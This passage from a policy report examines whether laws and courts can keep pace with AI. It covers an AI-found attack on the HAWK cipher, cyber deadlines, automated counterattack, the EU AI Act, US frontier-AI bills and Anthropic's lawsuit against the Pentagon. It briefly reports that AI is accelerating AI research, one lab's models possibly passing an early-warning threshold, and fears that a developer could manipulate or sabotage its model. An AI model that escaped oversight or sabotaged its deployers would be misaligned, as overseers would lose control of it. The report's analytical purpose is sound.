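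The model's 60 hours of work built on earlier research by people. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the scheme's mathematics could halve its security, and the model found one that worked. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. The AI may have brought the discovery forward by only a few days.

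The attack was still serious. For a small practice version of HAWK, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer, and a single large server could recover a key in under four hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates for the two versions meant for real use fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Breaking either version remains far out of reach, but the safety margin was much smaller than the designers had promised. Doubling the key size would restore that margin but remove HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency.

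Anthropic published its attack on HAWK on 28 July 2026. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells cryptography audits, reports that another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Only this public step took less than a day. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, and the checking took place in private at an ordinary pace.

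That step was quick because the designers could withdraw their own proposal without a vote or a hearing, and because the attack ran as a program, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for it. No bank or browser used HAWK, so there was nothing to replace. By contrast, SHA-1, a method of checking that a file has not changed, was widely used. Chinese researchers published an attack on it in 2005, and in 2022 NIST was still giving agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

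Anthropic's second result in July took longer to check than to find. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for protecting data, that uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack needs far too much data and computing for anyone to run it. The model found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) argues that models produce misleading results more readily than real ones, so claims that nobody can test by running a program will need expert attention for some time.

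### Legal deadlines

Laws set deadlines both for reporting attacks and for repairing flaws. In the United States, the main reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It will cover operators of essential services such as power and water. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive covers a similar group, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital parts.

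In June 2026, the US cyber-defence agency CISA issued *BOD 26-04*, which sets new deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws. The strictest deadline applies when the affected system is exposed to the internet and attackers already use the flaw, can automate the attack, and gain full control through it. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

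| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | An operator reasonably believes a substantial incident has happened | 72 hours | Final rule not published by 10 November |
| CIRCIA (US) | An operator pays a ransom | 24 hours | The same |
| NIS2 (EU) | An operator learns of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
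| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | A maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available | Reporting duty dates from 11 September 2026 |
| BOD 26-04 (US agencies) | A flaw meets all four conditions | Repair in 3 days | Agencies must comply from 7 December 2026 |

The US government has spent more than four and a half years on a rule that will give companies 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the rule is late. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that CISA expected to finish in September, after a gap in its department's funding had delayed meetings with industry. On 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

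Reporting deadlines start when an organisation learns of the attack. The median time to detection is 14 days, so a report filed at the 72-hour limit typically reaches the authorities about 17 days after the break-in. It does little for the victim and is mainly useful for warning other organisations before the same attackers reach them.

The repair deadline comes much closer to the attackers' pace. CISA's 2019 rule gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems exposed to the internet, and its 2021 rule gave them two weeks to fix most newly listed ones. According to Inside Privacy, the agency linked the new, shorter deadlines to AI, which has increased the number of flaws people find and the speed of attacks. CISA (2026) also lets agencies put off lower-risk repairs, which frees staff for the urgent ones. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use,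 requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

Three days may be too slow, since most of the early attacks CrowdStrike saw came within two days. Installing a patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so for the most dangerous flaws, the order requires agencies to check whether anyone has used the flaw against them. The order also depends on a patch being available, which was not the case in the attacks that pulled Mandiant's average below zero.

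### Why software may block an attack but not answer it

Many organisations let software disconnect a suspicious computer, lock an account or refuse incoming traffic without human approval. No government has announced a policy of letting software counterattack on its own.

Staff can usually undo a mistaken block in minutes. If software wrongly disconnects 20 laptops a month for half an hour each, the organisation loses ten hours of work, far less than it would lose in a successful ransom attack. But in a hospital or a power station, disconnecting the wrong machine could hurt someone, so operators there have good reason to keep a person involved. An organisation can also impose a block on its own network without anyone else's agreement, much as a broker can limit its own orders.

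The software can also work without identifying the attacker. Retaliation requires that identification, which is hard to make quickly because attackers route their traffic through other victims' computers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military networks, and some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates. Officials feared an Iraqi attack. Within about a month, investigators had traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them. Software that retaliated against the apparent source would have hit an internet provider in a friendly country.

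Governments have since taken weeks, months or years to name a culprit in public.

| Attack | Date | Public attribution by the US government | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | North Korea, December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry ransomware | May 2017 | North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya malware | June 2017 | Russia, February 2018 | Nearly 8 months |
| Winter Olympics opening ceremony | February 2018 | Russia, October 2020 | 32 months |
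| Viasat satellite network | February 2022 | Russia, May 2022 | 75 days |

These intervals overstate how long governments took to identify the attackers, because officials also wait to protect their sources, win allies' support or prepare charges. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had privately blamed Russian military hackers for NotPetya by November 2017, three months before the public announcement but still almost five months after the attack. In the Olympics case, the attackers had planted clues that pointed to North Korea, and a program that matched code against known groups could have immediately led investigators to blame the wrong country. AI may help investigators compare evidence faster, but it would also help attackers forge it.

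Striking back also means acting on someone else's computers, which needs legal authority. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no exception for victims who hack back. A 2012 presidential directive required the armed forces to get the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. A classified memorandum in 2018 gave the defence secretary advance authority to approve some of them, but officials still had to choose the target. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a government may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, and is responsible if it targets the wrong one. The rules also favour measures it can later reverse.

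Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that would block foreign attacks automatically and could also counterattack. He objected that an attacker could make the traffic appear to come from another country, so the United States might hit a hospital there. The agency did not confirm his account.

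Defenders have to block an intruder quickly, before it spreads, but retaliation is less urgent. It rarely stops the current attack, and it seldom has to happen within minutes to deter the next one, though supporters of a faster response can argue that an attacker who waits months for the consequences has little to fear. The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015, more than five weeks after the attack on Sony, and lost nothing obvious by waiting.

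Cases are difficult when stopping an attack means accessing someone else's computer. After hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021, many owners installed the patch but left the intruders' hidden access in place. In April, six weeks after Microsoft released the patch, a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove the hidden access from hundreds of computers in the United States without telling the owners first. The FBI removed one known type of file and did not repair the servers or look for anything else the hackers had left behind.

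## Legislatures and the pace of AI

The delayed US rule on reporting cyberattacks is an example of what lawyers call the *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Legislatures can act within days when their members are frightened, usually by handing broad powers to the executive.

### Why the law falls behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that the gap was widening because technologies were improving at an accelerating rate while legislatures, regulators and courts were becoming slower. Laws also tend to describe the technology of their day. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let investigators obtain emails more than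 180 days old without a warrant, because Congress assumed that people had abandoned any message they left on a server for that long. The provision stayed in the statute long after an appeals court found such searches unconstitutional in 2010.

Faster lawmaking would not remove a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and advised governments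 to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong.

The *Collingridge dilemma* becomes harder as technology develops faster. Suppose the harms of a technology become clear three years after it appears, and after seven years businesses depend on it so heavily that changing it is very expensive. A legislature that needs four years to write a law finishes just in time. If the technology develops and spreads twice as fast, the harms are clear after 18 months and the dependence sets in after three and a half years. A legislature that still needs four years to write the law now finishes two years late.

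### The EU AI Act

The European Union began early, when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The last of the Act's rules are due to apply in August 2028, more than seven years later. The dates below come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments), the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

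| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the two bodies reach a deal |
| 12 July 2024 | EU publishes the Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
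| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement starts for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people used it for. For example, software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, but a spam filter did not. Language models have no single use, so they fitted this scheme badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position. That position applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In April 2023, after postponing their committee vote several times, the Parliament's political groups agreed that systems like ChatGPT should meet extra requirements before going on sale,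 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*. Some members wanted a separate law instead. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models and requires developers of the most advanced ones to take measures against risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

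Passing the law took a little over three years. Much of the delay since then has come from two little-known standards organisations, which the Commission asked in May 2023 to write official European technical standards for the Act. Companies wanted these standards before the rules applied, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still writing the rest.

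In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. The Council gave its final approval about seven months later, at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and about a month before the rules for stand-alone systems would have taken effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems unchanged.

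### How far AI moves while lawmakers wait

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

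The multiplier gives a rough estimate of how much technical progress happens during a legal delay. If the faster pace lasted and other developers matched it, each month of delay would bring as much progress as two months used to.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent at the earlier pace | Range for multipliers of 1.3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postponement of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 32 months | 21 to 48 months |
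| Wait before most measures of the proposed US SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 36 months | 23 to 54 months |

These figures measure progress on benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how closely that progress tracks real-world usefulness. When METR included models from all developers, the index had sped up by a factor of only 1.4.

A constant doubling may also understate the change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is by a METR employee who did not take part in the assessment. She notes that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms alone double the overall pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to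 about tenfold because the easier discoveries are made first, and expects further gains if better models speed up research again. These estimates depend on a simple model of research, and she calls the result very uncertain.

Lawmakers also find out late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but METR published that judgement sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that the pace has hardly changed, because the clearest evidence comes from unreleased ones.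 He wants Congress to subpoena the rest of the evidence. Some people in this case know more than the legislature does, whereas Collingridge assumed that nobody could know enough early on.

### The bills before Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 2026. In the Senate, one bill would have required a kill switch and another would have banned superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect either to advance.

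*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models) as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What a developer would face | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|---|
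| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Needs approval before releasing a model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Must meet government safety standards, and is liable to third parties for a model's unintended actions | Government evaluators inside the companies |

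The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It is also the most directly aimed at pace, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed it on the day the new Congress meets in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, a month before the last of the EU's rules. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

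Agencies need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the late rule on cyberattacks shows that 18 months may be optimistic. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would be available almost at once. This authority is delegated in advance and requires no technical standard, only a judgement that the danger is serious. It is unclear how well the secretary could make that judgement before the evaluators arrive.

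Others have acted sooner. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### How a legislature acts in days

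Hijackers attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Three days later the Senate voted 98 to 0, and the House 420 to 1, to authorise the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against whoever he determined was responsible and anyone who had harboured them. President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 18 September. Barbara Lee, the only member to vote against it, asked her colleagues to pause and think through the implications.

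Congress did some bargaining in those three days, refusing a White House draft that would have let the president use force to pre-empt any future terrorism. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that he also refused a request the administration made minutes before the vote to add the words "in the United States", which could have authorised military force inside the country. But the resolution has no end date and does not specify an enemy or a place. By 2016 presidents had relied on it for operations in 14 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service. Barack Obama used it in 2014 against Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had disowned earlier that year.

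Congress took two weeks to pass the bank rescue of 2008. On 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The proposal would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on 29 September, by 228 to 205, and the Dow fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed an enlarged version on 1 October, the House followed on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours.

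Deliberation improved this law. Congress removed the ban on court review, set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and released the money in stages so that it could object to the last $350 billion. But Congress left the Treasury secretary wide discretion over what to buy. Less than two weeks after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on bank shares instead of mortgage assets. In December, after the Senate had failed to agree on a rescue for carmakers, the administration lent them money from the same fund.

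In both cases, Congress could move quickly because it decided who would act and left open most of what they would do. Members who disagree about policy can still agree in a few days on who should act. The president or the Treasury then makes the remaining choices at its own speed, and Congress has to pass another law to take the power back.

### Temporary powers and their renewal

An expiry date on an emergency law is supposed to make the legislature hold, in calmer times, the debate it skipped when it passed the law. Expiry dates have a mixed record of achieving this.

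| Power | Original term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British terrorism powers, 1974 | 6 months | Parliament renewed or re-enacted them until a permanent law replaced them in 2000 |
| US national emergency over Iran, 1979 | 1 year | Presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades |
| 16 surveillance provisions of the USA Patriot Act, 2001 | About 4 years | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and extended the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020 |
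| US bank rescue, 2008 | 15 months, or 2 years if the Treasury chose | The Treasury took the full two years, and the power ended in October 2010 |
| US authorisation of force, 2001 | None | Still in force |

These are famous cases, so they probably exaggerate how often temporary powers survive. The bank rescue ended on time, perhaps because the panic had passed and the programme was unpopular. Counterterrorism powers are harder to end, because a legislator who votes against renewal may be blamed for the next attack, and police and intelligence agencies have by then built their routines around them.

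An expiry date gives legislators leverage even when they renew the law. When Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the law behind the programme was due to expire two years later, on 1 June 2015. The approaching expiry forced Congress to vote, and after letting the law lapse for a day, it restored it without the bulk collection. For AI, a legislature could quickly pass a broad emergency power that expires after a year or two. But the expiry date does little if one person can renew the power with a signature, as US presidents have done with the national emergency over Iran.

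### The War Powers Resolution in 2026

The War Powers Resolution sets a 60-day limit on wars that Congress has not authorised, or 90 days if the safety of the troops requires it. The limit runs from the report that the president must make within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. The law also lets Congress order the troops home sooner. But in *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress overrule the executive without the president's signature. A resolution is therefore certain to bind the president only if he signs it or two-thirds of both chambers override his veto. In 2020, after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Congress passed a resolution to prevent a war with Iran. President Trump vetoed it four months after the strike, and the Senate failed to override him.

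When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Congress voted fast.

| Date | Day of the war | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 3 | The president's notice reaches Congress |
| 4 March | 5 | Senate rejects a resolution to end the fighting, 47 to 53 |
| 5 March | 6 | House rejects another, 212 to 219 |
| 7 April | 39 | The United States and Iran agree to a ceasefire |
| 16 April | 48 | House rejects a second resolution, 213 to 214 |
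| 30 April | 62 | Senate rejects the latest of several attempts, 47 to 50 |
| 1 May | 63 | The 60-day limit arrives, and the president tells Congress that hostilities have ended |

Both chambers voted within a week of the first strikes, so slowness does not explain these results. Most members sided with the president, largely along party lines. Time pressure mattered earlier, because neither chamber voted on the war before it began. Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna had introduced the House resolution in June 2025, but it waited more than eight months for a vote. By the time members voted, they were deciding whether to stop a war in progress, and those who would have opposed starting it could reasonably worry about stopping it halfway.

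The timing also affected what a vote could achieve. If Congress had used the full 36 days that the fast-track procedure allows, counting from the first strike, it would have finished on 5 April, two days before the ceasefire.

The 60-day limit put some pressure on Congress. Susan Collins, a Republican senator who had opposed the earlier resolutions, voted for the one on 30 April because the deadline was about to pass. That same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that the ceasefire had stopped the clock. The law has no provision for pausing it, and the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, which is an act of war.

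Earlier presidents had also found ways around the limit. Bill Clinton's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 lasted 78 days, and his lawyers argued that Congress had approved it by funding it. In 2011 Obama's administration said that its air operations over Libya did not amount to "hostilities". A statutory deadline restrains a government only if someone will enforce it, and courts have generally refused to hear war powers suits by members of Congress.

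### The case that there is enough time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the urgency is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. New models can therefore appear every few months while their effects on society take decades, which gives legislators time to see real harms and respond. The two want governments to make society more resilient and are wary of drastic rules based on speculation, such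 as keeping powerful models in a few hands.

If they are right, METR's estimate matters much less to lawmakers than it seems, because it measures the fast stage. Evidence from legal work supports their view. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) finds that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, because lawyers need time to learn the tools and change how they work. Human speed also limits the process, since somebody still has to understand a contract before signing it.

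Other evidence from 2026 points the other way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers do not usually pay that much more for tools they leave unused. The growth may not last, though: *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, down from 144 per cent the quarter before. Even 47 per cent a quarter would mean nearly a fivefold rise over a year. Revenue can also come mostly from a few heavy users, such as software companies, while hospitals and schools change very little.

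Average adoption is probably the wrong measure for institutions of restraint, because the first to adopt a powerful tool are often the people those institutions are supposed to check. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 did not need hospitals or schools to adopt anything, while the organisations defending themselves typically took weeks to install a patch. AI companies are the first to use their own models, so no slow-moving industry delays a new model's use in building the next one. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, though staff are poor judges of their own productivity and the true figure may be well below that.

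This suggests that some laws can wait longer than others. Employers will take years to adopt hiring software, and regulators can watch what happens, so the EU's postponement for high-risk systems may do little damage. Slow adoption is much less reassuring for frontier models, which can do harm while only their developer and a few skilled users have them. The EU kept its timetable for general-purpose models when it postponed the rest. In the United States, the proposals that cover frontier models are the ones that have not yet been voted on.

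Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on institutions using the time they have. The European standards bodies had more than three years but published only one standard.

### When waiting improves a law

The AI Act is better because it took so long. If the EU had finished it in 2022, it would have covered CV screening and credit scoring in detail but included very little about the models that most worried people a year later.

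A legislature should wait to regulate when waiting is expected to cost less than acting now. Suppose it can choose between two rules, with an even chance of picking the wrong one, and a wrong rule costs $100 million to live with and replace. Acting now costs $50 million on average. If waiting a year would reveal the right rule but allow the unregulated technology to do $30 million of harm, waiting is cheaper. If the technology spreads twice as fast and does $60 million of harm in that year, the legislature should act at once.

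The cost of being wrong matters as much as the speed. If the legislature could replace a bad rule for $40 million, acting now would cost only $20 million on average, and waiting would not be worthwhile even at the slower pace. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct therefore applies to laws as well as machines. One provision of the AI Act fits this advice. It classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

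## Courts, urgent orders and the volume of AI-written filings

A court cannot rule on AI until somebody sues, whereas a legislature can choose when to act. The ruling can come too late, because both sides need time to gather evidence and answer each other while the technology keeps changing. AI also makes legal documents so cheap to draft that more people sue and file more documents in each case. More judges would help with the volume, but each side would still need time to reply.

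### The New York Times against OpenAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and asked the court to order the destruction of models built with them. The companies' main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead and took charge of similar lawsuits from other courts. The two sides then spent months arguing over evidence, including 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the newspaper wanted to examine.

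By mid-May 2026, the file in the newspaper's case against OpenAI had more than 1,300 entries and the trial court was nowhere near a result, according to *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). An appeal would probably follow. OpenAI had meanwhile removed GPT-4, its leading model when the newspaper sued, from ChatGPT.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that delay changes which rulings judges are willing to make. Early in 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled in three months, while the *Times* case went from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266. The amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in AI that year would have ranked 25th in the world as a country's output. Fair use law allows judges to decide either way, and he expects few to choose a ruling that would cripple an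 industry of this size.

The rulings so far fit his argument but do not prove it. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Four months earlier, another judge had rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters's material. Ross had closed in 2021, so no large business depended on the ruling. But its tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters, which is an ordinary reason to reject fair use.

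Alsup ruled about ten months after the authors sued, so a judge who wants to can move an AI case quickly. The settlement also shows that a late ruling can still make a company pay. Delay weakens an order to stop more than an order to pay, because by then customers and suppliers depend on the product.

Delay can also hurt AI companies. Ross blamed its shutdown on the cost of the lawsuit, and Wilf-Townsend points out that hospitals may avoid useful AI tools for years because nobody has settled who is liable for mistakes.

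### How a US court can act within days

A judge who cannot decide a case in time can order the parties to leave things as they are until the ruling. US federal courts can issue several kinds of order for this purpose.

| Order | Whom the judge hears first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Sometimes only the side asking for it | Up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once for as long again |
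| Preliminary injunction | Both sides | Usually until the judge decides the case |
| Stay pending review | Both sides | Until an appeals court has reviewed the government's decision |
| Permanent injunction | Both sides, after the judge has decided the case | Indefinitely, unless a court changes it |

To get a restraining order without telling the other side, a party has to show that serious harm would happen before the opponent could reply. The order lasts only a short time, so a hearing has to follow soon. The federal rules set no deadline for ruling on a preliminary injunction, and a decision typically takes weeks and sometimes months.

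A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction asks whether the party requesting it is likely to win the case, whether that party would suffer *irreparable harm* without it, which side a mistaken ruling would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. Harm is irreparable if a court could not remedy it later. Lost sales usually do not count, because the losing side can pay damages for them, but they can count when the defendant is the federal government, which often cannot be made to pay damages.

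Judge Richard Posner reduced the comparison to a formula in a 1986 case between medical suppliers. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × (harm to the plaintiff from a wrong refusal) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant from a wrong order)

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win. If P is 0.8 and a wrong refusal would cost the plaintiff $500 million, the judge should grant the order unless a mistake would cost the defendant more than $2 billion. Few judges put numbers on these quantities, and some harms have no price.

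### Anthropic against the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Just over an hour later Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any business with it.

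Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The dates of the Washington case come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date | Days after filing | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
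|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 17 | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | 30 | | Judges refuse a stay but speed up the case |
| 19 May | 71 | | Judges hear both sides |
| 27 August | 171 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | 200 | | Judges rule for the Pentagon, two to one |
| 13 October | 218 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

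Lin found irreparable harm quickly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), three deals worth over $180 million had collapsed, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not recover such losses from the government. She also held that punishing a company for its speech is irreparable harm in itself. She saw little harm to the government, because her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. She gave the government a week to seek an emergency ruling from a higher court, but it appealed without asking for one.

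The Washington judges also accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it would be mainly financial. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), they weighed this harm against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, and ruled for the government without considering which side was likely to win the case. Under Posner's formula, comparing only the harms amounts to assuming that each side has an even chance of winning. The judges thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want, whereas Lin had written her injunction to avoid that.

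The time between Lin's two rulings improved the evidence. In March the government argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. By August it had backed away from the claim that the company could reach its models once the military had installed them, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government had also obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any damage from it, which Lin cited when she refused to delay her permanent injunction.

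The judge's final ruling came exactly six months after the president's announcement, when the phase-out would have ended. Without the March injunction, agencies would have finished carrying out the ban by the time she ruled. In the Washington case, the label stayed in force, so a later win for Anthropic could lift it but not recover the business lost in the meantime.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government could act first and hear the company afterwards. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping notice and a chance to reply, but the majority in Washington upheld an immediate designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both rulings can stand for now because Lin was applying a different statute. On 20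 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full Washington court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

Hegseth made his announcement about an hour after the president's, and Lin took 17 days to stop both. That was fast enough because most of the damage built up over months. If the harm had been complete in a day, a court could not have intervened in time.

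### More cases, and more paper in each

People have long had the right to sue in US federal courts without a lawyer (*pro se*), but few could manage the paperwork. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding cases brought by prisoners and organised mass lawsuits. They matched these to 46 million entries in court files from the 54 of 94 districts that publish full records. To check for AI directly, they ran a commercial detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026.

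| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
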